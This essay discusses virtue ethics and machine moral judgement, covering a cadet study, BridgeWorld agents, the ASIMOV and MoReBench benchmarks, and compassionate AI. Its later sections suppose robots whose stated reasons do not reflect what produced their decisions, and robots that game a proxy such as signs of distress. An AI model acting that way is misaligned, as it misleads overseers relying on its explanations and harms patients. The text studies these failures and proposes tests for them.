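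The step from the third claim to the fourth is more doubtful, because a machine also gives people new things to judge. If a robot decides when to ask a widow again about her pills, the nurse has to decide whether to overrule it. But the nurse learned how long to leave a grieving person alone by doing it herself and sometimes making mistakes. A trainee who has only watched the robot may be unable to tell when it is wrong. This loss of judgment would take years to show, so single-session experiments can't detect it.

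### Yang's reply

Yang objects that the conclusion follows only if people defer to machines on a large scale. Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku distinguish deferring, which is replacing one's own judgement with another's, from *heeding*, which is considering advice carefully while keeping control of the decision. People who heed a machine still exercise their own judgement.

Yang argues that people who work with a robot that reasons aloud should heed its reasoning rather than simply defer to it, because a machine cannot bear responsibility for what happens. For Aristotle, people are responsible for an action if it was up to them and they knew what they were doing. Yang thinks a sufficiently advanced machine could meet the first condition, since it could weigh alternatives, propose different goals and object to its instructions. It would fail the second, because knowing what one is doing includes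 grasping why it matters morally, which Yang, like Véliz, thinks requires feelings. Punishing the machine would also not satisfy its victims. The people who use it therefore remain answerable for the outcome, which gives them a strong reason to stay involved.

Yang also claims that working with such a machine could *improve* people's practical wisdom. A hospital committee that decides who receives an organ could have the machine collect the medical data, estimate the chances of survival and find similar cases, leaving itself more time for questions such as how to weigh the length of a life against its quality. Whenever the machine disagreed with them, the members would have to work out who was right, and would learn something either way.

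Another of Yang's reasons for keeping people in charge is that errors accumulate over a series of judgements. A machine that gets 95% of single judgements right will get five in a row right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and ten in a row about 60%. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier one. It also applies to people, so it supports having someone check the machine only if that person catches errors the machine misses.

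The reply is weak because people don't always stay involved when they have a reason to. They sign binding contracts without reading them, for example. Yang considers a similar objection from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who describes someone who comes home tired and watches television despite knowing that a walk would do him good. Yang answers that moral decisions often have higher stakes than an evening's exercise. Some do, and a nurse responsible for thirty residents would probably keep checking the robot's decisions about dangerous medicines. But people also develop practical wisdom through small judgements, such as whether to mention the tablets again at nine, and after a few months without complaints she is most likely to stop checking these. Yang accepts that children should not rely heavily on such machines while they are still learning to deliberate, and much the same may apply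 to trainee nurses.

Yang also thinks people can examine a machine's reasoning even if its inner workings are opaque, since it can explain itself in words, as language models already do. But the explanation may not reveal the machine's reasoning. The robot of 2023 talked fluently about its thoughts, yet a participant who examined every sentence would have learned only what the researchers had scripted. Discussing such an explanation may still exercise people's judgement, but it won't help them catch the machine's mistakes.

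### Cadets with a robot adviser

Researchers can observe how people treat a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets with an average age of 19. For three months, each cadet worked in a realistic command-and-control simulation with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets a robot with a human-like face and the other 21 a human assistant. At the end, the cadets had to choose who would die in an imaginary war.

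| Option | Soldiers | Civilians | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All die | All live | 6 million |
| 2 | Most die | Most live | 6 million |
| 3 | Some die | Some die | 5 million |
| 4 | Most live | Most die | 5 million |
| 5 | All live | All die | 4 million |

Every cadet chose three times. They first chose without advice, and 61% picked one of the three middle options. The assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favours option 5, and they chose again. Before the third choice, it recommended that they minimise civilian deaths even if more soldiers died, which favours option 1.

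After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human (48%) changed their answer. After the second, 28 of these 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended up back at their original answer. Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having made a lasting change. But in the whole study, only one cadet finished with an answer less protective of civilians than their first, while 19 finished with a more protective one. So almost none of the lasting change can have come from the first recommendation.

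It is unclear why the second recommendation had more effect, because it came last for everybody and was also closer to what most cadets had thought at the start. No group chose three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. Robot and human advisers appeared similarly persuasive, but with groups of this size, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly 26 percentage points either way, so one kind of adviser could be considerably more persuasive than the other.

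The cadets' comments on the robot were often dismissive. One wrote that it "does not know moral correctness", and another found it useful for intelligence but not for advice. None of the cadets with a human adviser doubted that he could reason morally, though one called him an idiot and another couldn't remember who he was. Yet despite the doubts about the robot's understanding, its advice changed about as many answers as the human's did. This suggests that knowing an adviser is a machine may not protect people from its moral influence.

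The cadets' written explanations sound more like heeding the adviser than deferring to it. At most 8% amounted to saying that the cadet was just following the adviser. Most gave reasons of their own, such as that fewer people would die, or that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not. One cadet moved only part of the way towards the first recommendation, because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". But people can be wrong about what changed their minds, and the advice contained no new facts, since the cadets had the death tolls from the start. Perhaps each recommendation drew their attention to a consideration they had underrated in a nearly balanced dilemma. Or perhaps many of them were inclined to go along with whatever a familiar assistant told them and then found a reason for it. Tossell and colleagues could test this by having the assistant recommend something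 with no good argument behind it. Cadets who only heeded advice should mostly keep their original positions.

A robot can influence people without having a view of its own. The researchers chose both of this robot's recommendations beforehand, and the second contradicted the first, so we can't tell from the results whether the robot had good moral judgement.

Tossell and colleagues recommend that designers make such advisers show competing values side by side instead of pressing one at a time. A care robot built this way might tell the nurse that the tablet becomes more important as the night goes on and that the widow has asked to be alone because it is the anniversary of her husband's death. The nurse would then make the decision herself and stay in practice at making such judgments. But the robot would still have selected those two facts from everything it had recorded that evening, and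 if it left out the anniversary, she might never know there was a decision to make.

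## Moral judgement learned from data

A robot that shows a nurse two facts about a refused tablet has selected them from everything it recorded. Nobody has written a rule that selects the right facts every time, and Aristotle thought that people learn to do this through long experience. Some researchers concluded that machines should learn it from experience too. They first built small simulated agents and logic programs, and more recent studies test large models trained on huge collections of text and images.

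### Why researchers wanted machines to learn virtue

Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, draw on Aristotle's point about experience to argue that a machine cannot have practical wisdom before it has learned from realistic data. Machine learning improves performance of a task through experience, just as people improve their virtues. They argue that if one equates good performance with virtuous action, it seems possible to build a machine on virtue ethics.

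They favour reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring higher rewards. For moral behaviour, they think the reward could come from other people's reactions, from the machine's reflection on what it has done, and from watching people who behave well. They reject adding an ethics module to a finished robot, because Aristotle locates virtue in the excellent use of all one's mental abilities.

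Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, also connects virtue with general ability. Saving someone from drowning takes both courage and the ability to swim. Stenseke thinks neural networks suit virtue ethics because they can pick up information that depends on context without general rules. Yet he cites a survey of more than 50 attempts to implement ethics in machines, none of which focused mainly on virtue ethics. Programmers had found virtues such as courage harder to code than rules or measures of good consequences.

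Berberich and Diepold's condition is difficult to meet because someone has to decide what counts as good performance. People's reactions are an unreliable guide. A widow might thank her care robot for letting her skip a medicine that is dangerous to skip, and her daughter might be annoyed by an accurate report. A robot that learned only from their reactions would learn to please them.

### Courage as a number

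Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, went on to build agents that learn virtues, and calls them the first technical implementation of their kind. In his general design, an agent that hears a call for help goes through six stages:

1. An input network classifies the situation and passes it to the relevant virtue, here courage.
2. The virtue selects an action.
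3. The agent carries out the action.
4. An outcome network classifies what happened.
5. A reward system scores the outcome by the agent's goal. Stenseke calls this score "eudaimonic", after Aristotle's word for flourishing.
6. A "phronetic learning system" strengthens the virtue if the score went up and weakens it if the score went down.

The agents live in a simulated world, BridgeWorld, where four bridges connect a central island to four others. Food grows on only one of the outer islands at a time. Every day, each of the 100 agents crosses a bridge to look for food and returns, using one unit of energy. Finding food provides 1.25 units. An agent that always knew where the food was would gain 0.25 units a day, while one that guessed would lose about 0.7 on average. The agents start with five units each, so they depend on one another for information.

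In the experiment, each virtue is a number between −1 and +1. An agent with honesty above 0 tells others where the food is, if it knows, and one with honesty below 0 lies. An agent with generosity above 0 gives food to beggars. Each agent has a one-in-ten chance of falling into the water on the way out, and another agent on the same bridge tries to rescue it if the rescuer's courage exceeds the strength of the stream.

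Stenseke's rules for rescues in BridgeWorld determine how much courage is best. Let *s* be the strength of the stream, which varies at random between −1 and +1. A rescue succeeds with probability (1 − *s*)/2, and if it fails, both agents drown. The expected number of deaths is therefore 1 + *s* if somebody tries and 1 if nobody does, so trying saves lives on average only when *s* is below 0. An agent with courage 0 tries in exactly those cases. If all strengths of stream are equally likely, a population of such agents would lose an average of 0.75 lives per fall. A population that always attempted a rescue would lose an average of one life per fall, as would one that never did.

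The agents don't know this and have to learn from their scores, which depend on their goals. Selfish agents score well by protecting themselves. Others seek praise and avoid blame, and a third type has both selfish and selfless aims. Suppose a praise-seeking agent with generosity −0.2 ignores a beggar. The beggar blames it, and its generosity rises to −0.1. Further blame raises its generosity above 0, so the agent starts sharing food, and praise then pushes its generosity towards +1.

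Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 days. In some versions, agents could also copy the virtues of an exemplar, meaning another agent with the same goal and a higher score. The table gives the average number of deaths per day. (Stenseke divides these numbers by five for his graphs, and the table multiplies them back.)

| Agents' goal | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no learning | 12.3 | Not run |
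| Selfish | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Mixed | 9.2 | 9.0 |

The agents with mixed aims did best. Praise-seekers did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing. Stenseke explains that praise encourages agents to attempt reckless rescues and give away food they need. The population changed even without learning, because most agents that died were replaced by a blend of two others, and the most self-sacrificing tended to die out.

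Exemplars helped the agents with mixed aims a little but made the selfish population much worse. A high-scoring selfish agent is good at being selfish, so copying it spreads the wrong traits faster. Aristotle would have called the skill these agents acquire cleverness, since it serves good and bad goals equally well.

Stenseke's agents learn from outcomes, so one might object that he has built a consequentialist machine under another name. He replies that outcomes guide the learning but an agent's character produces its actions, which is a fair description of the program. However, he judges his populations by how many agents die, and he accepts that this measure could miss equality, freedom, respect and justice.

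The agents' task also omits much of what makes practical wisdom difficult. Courage always handles calls for help and generosity always handles requests for food, so the agents never have to work out which virtue a situation calls for. Two virtues never conflict either, whereas honesty to a daughter can conflict with compassion for her mother. Stenseke acknowledges this and doubts that the links between situations, virtues and outcomes would be as easy to establish in the real world. His "phronetic" system adjusts the virtues to a goal he chose, but a practically wise person can also tell whether a goal is worth having.

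Stenseke's later doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), keeps the emphasis on learning but gives more weight to the setting. He argues that engineers should develop moral machines "bottom-up", paying close attention to the human practices in which the machines will work.

### Learning honesty from an admired seller

Bringsjord's laboratory used logic to model learning from exemplars. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, formalise a theory by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. She holds that people can use the word "honest" without being able to define it, as they can use the word "water" without knowing any chemistry. They pick out honest people by admiring them, and then study what those people are like. The program turns this into four definitions:

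1. *Admiration.* A learner admires an action if it is pleased, and believes that somebody else performed the action earlier and that the action's total value is positive. To find the total, the program adds up the value of the states that the action brings about, moment by moment up to some horizon, and subtracts the value of the states that it ends.
2. *Exemplar.* An agent is an exemplar for the learner if the learner has admired its actions at least *n* times.
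3. *Trait.* A trait pairs a kind of situation with a kind of action. The learner finds it by generalising from several occasions.
4. *Learning.* If the learner believes that an exemplar has a trait, it performs the same kind of action whenever it is in the same kind of situation.

The program can generalise by comparing two statements and putting a variable wherever they differ. From "honest when talking with Jack" and "honest when talking with Jill", it gets "honest when talking with anyone". Govindarajulu and his colleagues prefer this to the usual machine learning methods because people often learn virtues from a few examples, while those methods typically need a great many.

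They tested the program on a small invented market. A seller has one new item and one old item and describes both accurately. The learner, which already treats the seller as an exemplar, observes this and learns a form of honesty. When later asked about another item, it answers truthfully after 3.6 seconds of computation.

Under the formula, the learner says something if it believes that it is true and that saying it would do more good than harm, which is not quite what most people mean by honesty. A care robot with this trait would not tell a thief where the widow keeps her savings, provided its values already count theft as bad. But it would have no reason to tell the daughter about a refused tablet if it calculated that the news would only upset her. The robot's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the numbers that represent how good or bad each state is. Govindarajulu and colleagues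 leave the source of those numbers to future research, and they do not yet have an account of how a virtuous machine should deal with uncertainty.

Choosing teachers by admiration is also risky. The program counts an agent as virtuous if enough other agents treat it as an exemplar, so a popular fraudster could qualify. Stenseke raises a similar worry, since people disagree about who is virtuous and why. He is less worried that a learner could never surpass its teacher, because a pupil may have better judgement or a stronger will, and people also learn what to avoid from bad examples.

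### Written rules for robots that run on language models

Engineers now use large language models to control robots. These models have learned from text about kitchens, medicines and grief, whereas BridgeWorld's agents started from nothing. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how well such models recognise instructions that a robot should not follow, using a collection of questions they call the ASIMOV Benchmark.

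The researchers generated many of the scenes because staging real accidents would be dangerous. They gave a model an ordinary picture from a robot's camera and asked it to suggest a change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. A second model edited the picture. The first model then wrote several contexts for the edited picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a robot demolishing a wooden structure but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Other questions came from hospital injury reports, and some were dilemmas, a few of them from science fiction.

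The whole collection has almost three million instructions and possible actions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them, all in the test set. Some of the generated questions are also easy to answer from the wording alone. One example is an instruction for a recycling robot to ignore a curious child and crush the trash, which sounds wrong even without the picture. Sermanet and his colleagues therefore hand-collected some questions whose answers depend on the photograph, such as whether it would be undesirable to "place finger under this".

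They also gave the models a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that the model receives before each question. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to assess an instruction to leave a kitchen unattended with the stove on. It replied that this broke the constitution, cited a rule about hazards involving fire or electricity, and suggested turning the stove off first. The rule doesn't mention stoves, so the model had to recognise that this case fell under it, which in Kant's terms is determinative judgement.

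With the best model-generated constitution, the model's answers agreed with human labels 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with human-written constitutions. Whether an instruction is desirable is partly subjective, and some of the disagreements may be due to wrong labels. These results are from early 2025 and may not hold for newer models.

Sermanet and colleagues also tried to find out how much a constitution should leave to the model's judgement. A very short one relies on the model's existing tendency to behave well. A long, prescriptive one holds up better if somebody has tampered with the model. They report that the best length lies in between. They don't recommend a single constitution for all robots, because laws and customs differ. They value written rules mainly because people can read and change them, which is hard to do with the numbers inside a neural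 network.

A model can also rewrite the rules automatically to allow for more nuance, a process called auto-amending. This raised the agreement rate of one constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the amendments tended to make the rules more general. Auto-amending resembles revising a standard for a reason, the most demanding of the abilities that can be mistaken for reflective judgement. But the researchers decided that the rules needed revising, and they judged the revisions by agreement with people's labels. A robot that revised its own rules in a care home would have no such labels for the situation it faced.

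### Marking the reasoning instead of the answer

A nurse and a patient's daughter may disagree about when a robot should report that the patient has refused a tablet, and both may have a defensible view. A test that marks only the answer would have to mark one of them wrong. *MoReBench* (2025) avoids this by marking how a model reasons. In some of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, the model advises a person, for example on whether to force himself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, the model must act itself, for example as a research system that has to decide whether to bend reporting rules so that sick children get scarce medicine.

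For this benchmark, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and gave each one a weight from −3 to +3. For the widow's refusal, the criteria might include noticing that missing the medicine is dangerous (+3), mentioning the anniversary (+2), and recommending that someone hide the tablet in her food (−3). A response scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight.

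To check whether the marking criteria favour one side of a dilemma, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored an average of 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. The criteria therefore seem fair to both conclusions.

The same figures suggest a limitation, however. The experts were trying to reason well in about 500 words and still fell far short of a perfect score, probably because the criteria reward mentioning everything relevant, which a short answer can't do. Sullins describes phronesis as a skill of selection, and a wise nurse may name only the one consideration that settles the matter.

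*MoReBench* has a second score that corrects for length. It multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides by the average number of characters in its responses. A model that scored 60 with responses of 3,000 characters would get 20, while a model that scored 40 with 1,000 characters would still get 40. This can reward brevity too much. A model that scored 15 would get 60 if its responses averaged 250 characters. Neither score directly measures whether the model identified the right considerations and left out the rest.

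Checking every criterion by hand would take a long time, so the language model GPT-oss-120b does most of the marking. Compared with human experts on 7,176 judgements, it scored about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement in its worst category. GPT-5 scored slightly higher, at 77, but cost about 80 times as much. Random marking errors should partly cancel out over 1,000 dilemmas, but a consistent preference for certain phrases would not.

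The results cover models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it reasoned about morality. This gives reason to doubt that moral judgement will improve automatically as models become more capable in other ways. Aristotle similarly observed that young people can be good at mathematics but lack practical wisdom.

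A further 150 dilemmas tested whether models could reason within particular theories, including Aristotle's virtue ethics. The models favoured some theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty, over others. *MoReBench* suggests that this may be a side effect of common training methods. A model that tends to reason like a utilitarian could give a widow's family much the same advice every night, and they might not notice that it was leaving out considerations another theory would emphasise.

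### When the stated reason did not produce the answer

Suppose a care robot leaves the widow in peace for an hour, and an experienced nurse agrees with its decision. When the nurse asks why it waited, the robot says that the widow is mourning and can safely take her tablet later. But the robot's training may simply have made it give way whenever somebody says no, so that it would have waited just as long if the tablet had been dangerous to miss. In that case, the robot made the right decision and gave a good reason, but that reason did not produce the decision.

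Researchers call a stated reason *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. Faithfulness matters to the nurse because she will use the robot's reason to predict what it will do next. If she believes that the robot checked the medicine, she may leave it in charge on an evening when the tablet must be given on time.

The ASIMOV agreement rate measures verdicts. Gemini also gave a sensible reason about the stove, but a silly one would not have changed the rate. *MoReBench* measures stated reasons, but a model could get a full score for listing considerations that did not influence its decision.

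Many language models now write out a "thinking trace" before they answer, and *MoReBench* mainly scores these traces. It describes them as only partially transparent, even though the model generates them before the answer. For closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, the available text is usually a generated summary of the trace, which *MoReBench* compares to a self-report. A summary can omit the step that decided the answer. Researchers can read the full traces of open models, but these may also leave out something that influenced the model.

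Experiments can test whether a stated reason affected the robot's decision. A researcher could delete the sentence about mourning from the robot's trace and let the robot continue. If it made the same decision every time, the sentence probably contributed little, though the robot might have taken the same fact from its other records. She could also change something that should not matter, such as the order in which the robot considers its options. If the robot always chose the first option and always explained its choice by the widow's grief, its explanations would be unfaithful.

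The older designs are much easier to check because they do so little. The program that learned honesty in a market derives its answer by a logical proof, so the proof shows how it actually reached that answer. A BridgeWorld agent gives no reasons, but anyone can read its courage and the strength of the stream and see why it attempted a rescue. However, even the market program's proof starts from values that somebody supplied, and it cannot show whether those values were good.

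People's explanations can be unfaithful too. The military cadets who changed their answers after a robot's advice may not have known why. But a manufacturer can replay the same evening to its robot a thousand times with one detail altered, which nobody can do with a nurse. So we can learn more about a robot's real reasons than about a person's, if the manufacturer runs the tests and lets others see the results.

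### Which parts of practical wisdom the tests cover

The four functions that Kristjánsson and his colleagues assign to practical wisdom make it easier to see what the designs and tests leave out.

| Design or test | Noticing what matters | Regulating emotion | A picture of the good life | Settling conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeWorld | Built in | Absent | A goal that Stenseke chose | Absent |
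| Honest seller | Limited to generalising from examples | A formula for admiration | Values that the researchers supplied | Absent |
| ASIMOV Benchmark | Tested most directly | Not tested | Not tested | Tested a little, in the dilemmas |
| *MoReBench* | Tested in writing | Not tested | Tested only as reasoning within a given theory | Tested in writing |

*MoReBench* tests moral perception under easier conditions than a robot would face. Almost 39% of its criteria concern identifying relevant considerations, but someone has already described each situation, in about 195 words on average, and has probably included most of what matters. A robot in the widow's sitting room gets hours of sound and pictures, most of which don't matter, and has to notice the anniversary for itself. The ASIMOV questions with pictures come closer to this, although the question still draws the model's attention to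 a particular instruction.

About 24% of the criteria in *MoReBench* concern how a model brings different considerations together, which is a large part of settling a conflict between virtues. A model can do this well on a written test and still fail in practice, where it has to weigh the same considerations again when the widow changes her mind halfway through the evening. Many of the ASIMOV questions give a model little to weigh. Leaving a stove unattended, for example, has little benefit to set against the risk. In one ASIMOV dilemma, most people would easily choose between a superintelligent machine taking over the world's economy to make paper clips and making a reasonable number.

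Neither test measures whether a model has its own view of what makes a life go well. *MoReBench* comes nearest, because a model can argue as Aristotle would in one dilemma and as Bentham would in the next. But an actor can do the same, so being able to argue from any view of the good life is not evidence that the model holds one.

The tests don't measure emotional regulation, at least in the sense of correcting one's own feelings. That omission may be appropriate if models have no feelings. Researchers could still test a substitute, for example by having someone shout at a care robot and then checking whether the robot responds to the next resident's refusal as it would have if no one had shouted. A robot that became curt after an insult would have a fault much like bad temper, whether or not it felt anything.

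### Compassion as the goal

All these systems need somebody to supply a goal or standard, such as a score in BridgeWorld or agreement with human labels. In *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, Graves and Compson propose the relief of suffering as the goal. In people, compassion is an emotional response to someone else's suffering that moves them to relieve it. Graves and Compson think a corresponding response in AI could guide its moral decisions and provide the part of practical wisdom that evaluates what is good or bad in a situation. A compassionate AI system would aim explicitly to relieve suffering, rather than pursue a proxy. They expect this to reduce harm in health care and help protect patients' autonomy.

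This would be a better goal for the care robot than the number of tablets swallowed. If the robot bullied the widow into taking her medicine, it would at least count her distress as a harm. It would also have a reason to treat a dangerous medicine differently from a harmless one, since illness causes suffering too.

However, a robot can't observe suffering directly. It has to infer it from tears, tone of voice or what people say, so engineers again need a proxy to measure whether the robot has succeeded. If they rewarded it for fewer signs of distress, it might learn to change the subject whenever the widow mentioned her husband. Her voice would become more cheerful, and the robot's score would rise. A human carer could make the same mistake, but her own feelings might help her notice that something was wrong. A robot without feelings would need some other way to find out.

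The main difficulty would remain even if the robot could measure suffering perfectly. On the anniversary, the widow wants to sit by herself and grieve. Her grief is painful, but she does not want anyone to take it away. If she also had a toothache, she would want help with that immediately. The robot must be able to determine which suffering to relieve, how to relieve it, and when to leave someone alone. This ability is a large part of the practical wisdom that compassion was supposed to supply.
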